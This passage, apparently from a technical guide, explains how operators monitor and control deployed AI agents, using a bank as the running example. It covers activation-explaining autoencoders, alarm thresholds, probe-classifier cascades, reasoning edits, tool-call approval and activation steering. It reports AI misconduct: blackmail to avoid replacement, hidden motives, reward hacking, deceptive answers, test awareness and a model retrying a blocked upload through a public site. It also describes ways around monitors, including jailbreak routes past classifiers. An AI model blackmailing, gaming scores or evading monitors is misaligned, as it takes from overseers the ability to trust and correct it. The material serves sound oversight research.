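The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. They then checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and the precomputed answer influenced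 the output more than the tool's result did. The graph is good evidence that the model computed the answer early and relied on it, but it provides little evidence about intent. The conclusion about intent rests on the verbaliser's choice of words.

In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Long before the model used the other language, explanations mentioned it as if it were the user's native language. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the responses, and they found such examples in the data. They also tested explanations by editing them. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of a half-finished poem and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

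The most widely reported finding comes from one of Anthropic's safety tests, in which a model due for replacement learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The test checks whether the model resorts to blackmail. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but an explanation of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

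To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation of any token referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of runs in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test there, and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai and 4 per cent, or 2 out of 50, in Claude Code transcripts. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

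Nobody can directly observe whether the model represented the situation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect whether it did. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same for all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When they steered the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing, measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. These results make the measure hard to dismiss as noise, but 26 per cent is still not a reliable estimate of how often the model recognises a test, because the rule of counting any one token in 50 is arbitrary.

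The measure also missed cases. In the blackmail scenario, suspicion appeared more often in the written reasoning than in the explanations. Random sampling partly explains this. If the relevant passage takes up 1 per cent of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). But even the explanations for tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it. An operator therefore can't treat explanations that raise no concern as proof that nothing was wrong.

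### Finding a hidden motive

Case studies can make a method look better than it is, because researchers choose which ones to publish. Anthropic also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which its trainers had planted a motive. Some of the model's training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The preferences included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to consult a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, had to discover the motive behind these habits.

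Agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive that connected those habits. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model. A bank investigating a rented model would not have such an autoencoder.

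That is a large improvement, but the rate is still low, and the improvement depended on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual habits. The method also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they often found the invented study there almost at once.

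The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its own weights already contained information about the study. When an explanation named the study, the name could have come from the activations or from those weights. Either source is good enough for an auditor checking whether a motive exists, but an investigator trying to learn why the assistant sent one particular message needs the name to come from the activations.

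### What explanations cost, and which can run live

The table assumes that the verbaliser writes 50 tokens a second and produces explanations one at a time. It covers two explanation lengths, an assumed 150 tokens and the approximately 500 tokens that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give for their own.

| What the operator explains | At 150 tokens each | At 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 150 tokens, 3 seconds | 500 tokens, 10 seconds |
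| 20 flagged tokens | 3,000 tokens, 1 minute | 10,000 tokens, over 3 minutes |
| Every token of a 10,000-token session | 1.5 million tokens, over 8 hours | 5 million tokens, nearly 28 hours |

Explanations don't depend on one another, so a host with spare capacity could generate all 20 in parallel and finish in 3 to 10 seconds. Parallel generation could also speed up explaining the full session, but the host would still generate 150 to 500 times as many tokens as the session contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, even for a single transcript.

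Explaining every token is therefore not feasible for live monitoring, but explaining a few is, if something else picks them and the action can wait. At the bank, a probe could flag the tokens around a suspicious payment, the harness could hold the payment, and the explanations would be ready within seconds. Reading twenty explanations of 150 tokens each, about 2,250 words in total, would take about nine minutes at four words a second, so in practice another language model would have to summarise them first and might add errors. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's internal monitoring is similarly ordered by compute, with activation probes using the least and investigating agents using more.

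Simpler readouts could cover every token. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a preliminary result, the J++ lens, which turns a layer's activations into a list of words with one matrix multiplication. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses. A list of words gives an investigator less information than a paragraph, but a program can scan it for words such as "error" or "fake" as the model writes.

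An operator also needs an autoencoder for its own model. Anthropic has released training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement-learning stage of the autoencoder's training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, which a bank could afford. The autoencoders seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, but the researchers did not study this carefully, so a bank should check the explanations again after each update.

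Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards research likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. He wants white-box monitoring to catch misaligned behaviour in deployed models as it happens. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy this monitoring because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team's other priority is tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, as it has done after recent security incidents. Natural language autoencoders currently suit this second purpose much better because an investigator working after the event can wait for the explanations and check them against other evidence.

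## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

A monitor produces a score, and the bank's software must use it to decide whether to let a payment through, hold it or alert an employee. The simplest rule is a threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones.

### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose the bank's assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The probe catches 95 of the harmful sessions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its 10,094 alerts are real.

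The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and h is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. For half of the alerts to be real, f has to be about as small as h. Here that means one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless sessions, when the probe raises one in every 100.

In a test with a 50 per cent base rate of misconduct, 99 per cent of the same probe's alerts would be real. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, including Kimi K3, gamed the scoring in 50 to 96 per cent of runs on three agent benchmarks, though it defines gaming broadly enough to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. Goodfire also claims that its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of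 thought, and that checking everything with a language model would be prohibitively expensive. These are a vendor's claims, and even if they hold, a bank can't use them to work out how many of its own alerts would be real.

If the bank can't get a better probe, it can raise the threshold. The table assumes that session scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless sessions and 3.97 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the rates in the example. The last column assumes that a missed case costs the bank £2,000 and a false alarm £4.

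| Threshold | Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real (per cent) | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 66,801 | 0.1 | £269,000 |
| 2.33 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9 | £50,000 |
| 3.0 | 83 | 1,350 | 5.8 | £39,000 |
| 3.5 | 68 | 233 | 23 | £65,000 |
| 4.0 | 49 | 32 | 60 | £102,000 |

At these prices the best of the five settings is 3.0, which lets 17 harmful sessions through every day. If a missed case cost £20,000, the bank would do better with 2.33.

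For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, each missed attack still counts for much more than each false alarm. If the bank used the same weights and had 10,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one, it would be treating one missed harmful session as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

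The bank should also ask a supplier whether a false positive rate is per tool call or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of tool calls, and its errors are independent, a harmless session with 200 tool calls has an 87 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm.

### Adding a second monitor

The bank could have a second monitor check every session that the probe flags. If this monitor has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real alerts and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. That leaves about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real, and the bank misses five more harmful sessions than with the probe alone. If the bank instead ran both monitors on every session and acted when either one fired, it would catch nearly all 100 harmful sessions but get about 19,900 false alarms.

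The figure of 190 assumes that the two monitors make errors independently, which is unlikely. The probe flagged those 9,999 harmless sessions because something in them resembled fraud, and the same thing may trigger the second monitor. A customer who pastes in a scam message and asks whether it is genuine could set off both. If the second monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of these sessions instead of 1 per cent, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8 per cent of alerts are real. At 30 per cent, only 3 per cent are. The bank therefore needs to measure the second monitor's false positive rate on harmless sessions that the probe has flagged, because the rate on general traffic could be far lower.

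Monitors of different kinds seem to share fewer errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two language models that Anthropic had trained to recognise requests for help with weapons. The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain such help. The two language models agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the larger of them. Averaging the probe's score with the larger model's stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the two language models' scores.

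The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well. A bigger limitation for the bank is that every exchange in the test was an attempted attack, so while the test shows that the probe and the language model tend to miss different attacks, it can't show whether they raise different false alarms.

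### Google's cascade with two thresholds

A cascade saves money by using the expensive monitor only where the cheap one is unsure. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score:

- at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless
- between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides
- at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without consulting the language model

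With thresholds of 1 and 5, for instance, a prompt that scores 0.4 passes, one that scores 2.7 goes to the language model, and one that scores 6 raises an alarm.

The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it passed about 8 per cent of cases to Flash. The paper also reports that a cascade beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The 8 per cent and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, since sending Flash 8 per cent of prompts, if they were of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

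The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the results are good evidence that a cascade can roughly match a language model for much less money, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate. Beyond the best setting, sending more cases to the language model increased the error, presumably because the probe was already right about many of them and the language model got them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

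An operator has to set the lower threshold carefully, because the language model never reads sessions that score below it. Suppose the bank sends every session above a single threshold to a language model that costs 1p per session, has the same rates as the second monitor above, and makes errors independent of the first monitor's. At a threshold of 2.33, the language model reads 10,094 sessions for £101 a day, and the cascade catches 90 harmful sessions with 100 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 means it reads 66,900 sessions for £669 a day, and the cascade catches 94 harmful sessions with 668 false alarms. Reading every session would cost £10,000 a day.

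### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

Anthropic developed its cascade to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Attackers got past it by scattering a question across the functions of a computer program, or by having Claude answer in riddles that seemed harmless when read without the prompt. Anthropic then switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but computing costs rose by 50 per cent.

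In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe as production-grade, a linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25, so the exchange continues. With a classifier score of −2, the final score would be 0.2 and the system would refuse. In Google's cascade, a very high probe score is enough for an alarm, whereas in Anthropic's system the classifier always reads the exchange before the system refuses. Because the probe's alarm only triggers a second check, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low.

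| System | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real traffic refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving comes from the first stage, which has to cover all traffic. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one accounted for about 77 per cent of the compute. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer, compared with about 8 billion for a small language model. An operator that rents a closed model could still run two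 text classifiers in sequence. That arrangement used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although newer models and better engineering accounted for much of the saving.

In December 2025, Anthropic measured the system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, where it scored real Claude traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent. The paper compares this with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic researchers had reported for the first version in 2025. The improvement looks smaller in the paper's own table, where the earlier version refused 0.073 per cent and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

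The improvement in security is also uncertain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. They would have expected to find fewer than two at the rate vulnerabilities were found in the cascade of two classifiers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A refusal rate on real traffic doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges the system let through. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The drop doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges got through either, and it is an improvement only if the detection rate hasn't fallen.

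*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that neither company's cascade addresses a misaligned model, which might learn during training to evade the probe. OpenAI's internal system does cover the conduct of the company's own agents. In that system, a model reviews activity after the probes and before the investigating agents.

### Testing a threshold before and during use

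A threshold, like the probe itself, needs to be tested on data from a different source. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using ordinary non-coding prompts, then tested it on coding prompts. At the same threshold, one version of their MultiMax probe wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of short ordinary prompts and 82 per cent of long ones. A bank that tested only short questions about account balances would not discover such a problem until customers uploaded long mortgage documents.

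The test also has to be large enough to measure low false-alarm rates. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, the bank can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, it needs 30,000 harmless sessions with no alarms. Estimates of detection rates are even less precise because harmful examples are scarce. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 test cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent.

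The bank can use recorded incidents to test whether an alarm would have come in time. It would feed each session to the monitor in its original order, record when the first alarm occurs and compare that with the time of the harm. It should keep some incidents out of the monitor's design and the choice of threshold, since a monitor built to catch one theft will probably catch a replay of it. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts by testers to defeat them.

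Replaying an incident through a probe also requires the original model or its saved activations. Henry points out that METR could not query the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.

Once the monitor is running, somebody has to look for harmful sessions that it missed. In the bank example, the probe alone leaves 989,906 sessions unflagged, and five of them are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including one. Looking just below the threshold is more efficient. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, about four of the five missed sessions score between 1.5 and 2.33, along with roughly 57,000 harmless ones, and a language model could read that many. But the bank still needs some random samples, because a new kind of fraud unlike the training examples may score very low.

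Alert counts can reveal some kinds of drift, meaning a gradual change in the traffic or the model that makes a monitor less accurate. If the false positive rate rose from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the bank would get about 1,000 extra alerts a day, far more than the typical chance variation of about 100. A drop in detection is much harder to see. If the probe caught only 50 of the 100 harmful sessions, the daily total would fall from 10,094 to 10,049, well within normal variation. To detect that drop, the bank has to rerun the probe on its labelled harmful cases at regular intervals, not just after an update, and add new cases as it learns of new kinds of fraud.

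## Pausing or redirecting a model through its text and tools

After an alarm, an operator can do a lot by changing the text the model reads or controlling its tools, without modifying its activations. The table orders these interventions from mild to severe.

| Intervention | Access it needs | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops to ask a question | The ordinary text interface | Errors the model doesn't register |
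| The operator adds an instruction during the run | A harness that accepts new messages | The old instructions, and the work based on them |
| The operator edits the reasoning or inserts text into it | Raw reasoning that the operator can write to, so in practice an open-weight model | Whatever led the model to that reasoning |
| The harness holds a tool call for approval | Control of the harness or of the system that receives the call | The plan behind the call |
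| Another model takes over the task | A second model and a record of the work so far | Mistakes in that record; the effects of finished actions |
| The operator ends the run | Control of the harness or the host's machines | The task itself, and anything half-finished |

A bank that rents a closed model can do all of these except edit the reasoning.

The mildest intervention, pausing to ask the user a question, is already common. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 per cent) or get approval for an action (11 per cent). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 5 per cent of users' interruptions changed what the task required.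 Most of this experience therefore comes from people helping an agent with its task, and it provides little evidence about how well they would stop one that was doing harm.

### Writing into the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes software that watches a model's reasoning for a trigger, such as the marker that opens it or the word "wait". The software then inserts a first-person sentence, and the model continues from there. One test hid an unrelated instruction in the data the model had to process, as an attacker might do in an email. With a reminder in the prompt, an open model with 32 billion weights ignored 46 per cent of these instructions. Adding a second reminder in the reasoning raised this to 66 per cent, though about a third of the instructions still worked.

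In a separate test, adding a sentence at the start of the reasoning raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points, from under 20 per cent. This worked less well in the middle or near the end. Other research finds that early changes matter most. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), a monitor checks each reasoning step and inserts a phrase of one to five tokens if the step looks unsafe. "Think safely" redirected the models, but "Wait, think again" did not. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that short safety phrases at the start can work better than longer ones. *REACT* (2026) tested a single early change to a model's activations and found that replacing only the next token produced about 98 per cent of the same safety gain.

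These gains may arise because an early safety phrase makes a model more reluctant without improving its reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that open models' activations at the first token, before any visible reasoning, largely predicted whether they would refuse a request. They also found that existing safety interventions mostly made models refuse too much. At a bank, that reluctance could mean refusing legitimate rent payments.

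### Correcting a model partway through

Alarms often come well after the first few tokens. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave open models mathematics and programming problems with some details wrong. They stopped the reasoning at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through and inserted a correction. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. In roughly 80 per cent of the errors, the model questioned the correction and did not work it into its answer, a failure they call self-doubt.

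The researchers then added a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that the user had sent the update and that the model had verified this. The problem disappeared on two easier sets of mathematics problems but persisted to some extent on harder mathematics and on programming. Continuing from the correction usually took less reasoning in total than starting again. A correction in a new user message worked slightly less well than one in the reasoning, but better than one without the extra sentence. This is encouraging for operators of closed models, who can only add messages. Wu and colleagues could not test such models directly, so they approximated the test with GPT-5.4-Mini, which wrote its reasoning as part of its answer, and found the same failures.

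A sentence saying that a correction is trustworthy could also make a false correction more convincing. *Thinking Intervention* warns that a public interface for editing reasoning could help attackers get past a model's safeguards, which is a good reason for developers to limit who can use one.

Telling a model to hurry can backfire too. On hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, lowering accuracy by up to 30 per cent. GPT-OSS with 120 billion weights did this more often than the version with 20 billion. When software closed the reasoning section early, models often continued reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long, so an operator who needs a model to stop has to halt token generation.

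Models can also return to their original line of reasoning after an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, noise and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine open models, using only problems that all nine could solve. The models usually recovered and gave the right answer, especially the larger ones, though recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning. This tendency is reassuring when the inserted text is wrong, but it could also lead a model to abandon an operator's valid correction.

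In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used scenarios in which open models blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves had almost no effect on how often the models went through with the blackmail, but in 65 per cent of cases the plan in the nearby text shifted. An overseer who read only the next line or two could easily conclude that the correction had worked.

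The researchers had more success when the model supplied the sentence. They had it generate several continuations from the same point, chose one that expressed the doubt they wanted, and let the model continue from there. For some kinds of sentence, this eliminated the blackmail. But ideas they removed from the reasoning could reappear later, and statements of the plan itself were hard to remove. An operator using this method would have to pause the agent while the model produced the alternatives, and keep checking afterwards.

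Models often fail to notice edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models were only modestly better than chance at detecting changes, and often no better than chance even when half of the reasoning was missing. An edit that goes undetected can still fail to change the outcome.

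### Interfaces for editing a chain of thought

Several prototypes let people make these edits by hand. *Vis-CoT* (2025) draws the reasoning as a graph in which a user can flag, delete or add steps. *Co-CoT* (2025) works through conversation and asks whether the user wants to change any step before the model gives its final answer. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose a lasting record of shared reasoning that people can challenge and revise, but they have not yet tested it with users.

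*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that arranges the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, as a tree of topics and pauses when it reaches an assumption that the user could clarify. In a user study, sixteen people thought through personal dilemmas using both Hippo and a version that showed the reasoning as editable text. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the text version. Their satisfaction with the final answer did not differ significantly between the two.

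Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them to. One said they knew the plain text was editable but didn't know where to start. The pauses are probably the most useful part of the design for an operator, because they direct them to the few steps where an answer would help. But the study measured how people felt about a decision in their own lives, not whether they could find an error in an agent's work.

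### Changing an agent's instructions

An agent has usually acted on its old instructions by the time new ones arrive. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents 60 per cent of the way through tasks on websites. In one failed run, the agent received the user's new starting point for a journey but left the old one in the map's "From" field and reported travel times for the wrong route.

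Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55 per cent of tasks after the user interrupted to add a requirement. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption. The 55 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of interrupting, because the model might have failed many of the tasks even with full instructions from the start.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with eight newer models in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Each model received the same final task both all at once and through a conversation in which the user changed and withdrew requirements.

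| Model | Fully correct, task given at once (per cent) | Fully correct, after many changes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 20.0 |

The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. The average score was 0.778 when the task was given all at once, 0.734 in long conversations where the requirements stayed the same, and 0.469 in equally long conversations where they changed. Standard methods of summarising the conversation barely helped, since a summary can keep both the old requirement and the new one. A separate program that maintained a list of current requirements raised one model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Even a perfect list raised it only to 0.549 while the old conversation remained in the model's context.

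After several corrections, an operator may therefore do better to start a new run with one clean statement of the task. The new run needs an accurate list of what the agent has already done, or the agent may make the same payment twice.

### Checking before an action or after it

A harness can hold a tool call until a program or a person has checked it. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, 6 of them irreversible, and a check takes 3 seconds. Checking all of them adds 600 seconds to the run. Checking the 6 adds 18 seconds, but software first has to identify them. If it recognises a share d of the irreversible calls and wrongly holds a share f of the reversible ones, then on average

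delay = 3 × (6d + 194f) seconds

and, if its errors are independent, the chance that at least one irreversible call goes unchecked is 1 − d⁶.

| What the harness checks | Added delay | Runs with an unchecked irreversible call (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 600 seconds | 0 |
| Irreversible calls, perfectly identified | 18 seconds | 0 |
| Calls flagged with d = 0.95 and f = 0.05 | 46 seconds | 26 |
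| Calls flagged with d = 0.99 and f = 0.20 | 134 seconds | 6 |

For a bank, the last setting is much better than the one above it, because it misses far less and takes about a minute and a half longer. In practice, the bank could hold every call that isn't on a list of calls known to be reversible. If a person checked the calls at a minute each, all 200 would take over three hours and the 6 would take six minutes.

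Whether a call is reversible can depend on the circumstances. A command that discards changes to code does no harm if the programmer has saved everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's automated check therefore looks at the state of the code before such a command runs. It also looks at whether code is about to go to a public or private destination.

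Reversible calls can go ahead while a check runs alongside them. A check after the action has more evidence because it can use the result, such as a failed transfer. But the agent keeps working while the check runs. If the agent makes one call per second and the check takes three seconds, three more calls may build on a bad one, and the operator may have to undo them all. An operator can also make some irreversible actions temporarily reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for a minute.

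In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's default of manual approval with auto mode on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs. Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent of them. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and fatigue from repeated requests probably contributed. The announcement doesn't give the classifier's false positive rate, so operators can't tell from it how often the classifier would block safe commands.

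The evidence is weaker for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Simon Willison, a software developer, worries about this more than about accidental damage. An outside company tested 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, and an attacker who could refine attacks against auto mode might do better.

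Blocking a tool call leaves the model free to try something else. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A bank could use a similar rule to pause the whole run, because repeated blocks suggest a problem with the model's plan.

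### Handing over or ending the run

If the alarm casts doubt on the model itself, the operator can give the task to another one. The second model may believe a false report from the first that a transfer went through if the bank passes on the whole conversation. It is safer to pass on the customer's original request and the payment system's records instead. The second model will probably have to repeat some reasoning, especially if the first is a closed model whose reasoning can't be transferred.

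Ending the run prevents new tool calls, but a call that the harness has already sent may still take effect. Ending the run can also cause harm by leaving a task half done. Suppose the assistant is moving a customer's rent payment from one account to another. It cancels the old standing order, but an alarm ends the run before the assistant can set up the new one. The rent then goes unpaid even though the assistant made no mistake.

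The bank can reduce this risk by designing its tools to be interrupted safely. One tool could replace a standing order in a single operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Where that isn't possible, the harness can record each step and how to reverse it, and give every payment a unique reference so that repeating a request doesn't send the money twice. For a less urgent alarm, the harness can preserve the agent's work by letting it finish the current operation before pausing. If the agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, the harness should stop it immediately and leave the bank's staff to repair whatever is half-finished.

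## Steering a model by changing its activations

An operator that hosts its own model can also change the model's activations while it runs. In the experiments by Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, the model questioned many of the late corrections, which were inserted as text. Changing activations adds no text to the conversation, so the model has no inserted sentence to question, and someone reading the transcript can't see what the operator changed.

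### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to make fewer false reports about failed transfers. Its engineers collect examples in which the model makes a false report and matching examples in which it tells the truth. They record the activations at one layer and average each group. Take a layer with only two numbers. If the false reports average (2.2, 2.1) and the honest ones (1, 0.5), the difference is (1.2, 1.6). Dividing this by its length, which is 2, gives a direction of length 1:

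v = (0.6, 0.8)

While the model runs, the host adds a multiple of this direction to the activations h:

h' = h + αv

The later layers then use h' instead of h, and the weights stay the same. This pushes the model towards false reports when α is positive and away from them when α is negative.

The projection h · v measures how far the activations lie along the direction. For h = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Adding −1.5v gives (2, 1) − (0.9, 1.2) = (1.1, −0.2), which has a projection of 0.5. Because v has length 1, adding αv changes the projection by α.

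A direction can also come from a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap, who used single neurons to search for harmful text, report that the same kind of neuron steers open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. Whatever direction they use, the engineers still have to choose a layer and a strength. When Ramp, a US expense-management software company, experimented with a Qwen model, steering the early layers corrupted grammar and steering the late ones disrupted fluency. *vLLM Hook v1* lets whoever runs the server set the direction, layers and strength separately for each request, so the bank could steer one customer's session without affecting the others.

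### Constant, conditional and capped steering

The simplest policy is to add the same multiple of v at every token, but this also changes activations that were already fine. For example, the activation (1.2, 0.6) has a projection of 1.2, close to the honest average of 1.0. Constant steering with α = −1.5 moves the projection to −0.3, much further from that average.

Conditional steering adds the direction only when a monitor fires. Capping sets a limit τ and removes only the part of the projection above it:

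h' = h − max(h · v − τ, 0)v

With τ = 1.5, the projection of the activations (2, 1) exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the host subtracts 0.5v and gets (1.7, 0.6). The activations with projection 1.2 stay as they are. The table shows the projection after each kind of steering, assuming the monitor in the third column fires above 1.5.

| Projection before steering | Constant, α = −1.5 | Conditional, α = −1.5 | Capped at 1.5 |
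|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Conditional steering is abrupt near the threshold. A projection of 1.4 is unchanged, while one of 1.6 drops to 0.1, so a false alarm has the same effect on the model as a correct one. A cap hardly changes a borderline case, but it may also change a bad one too little.

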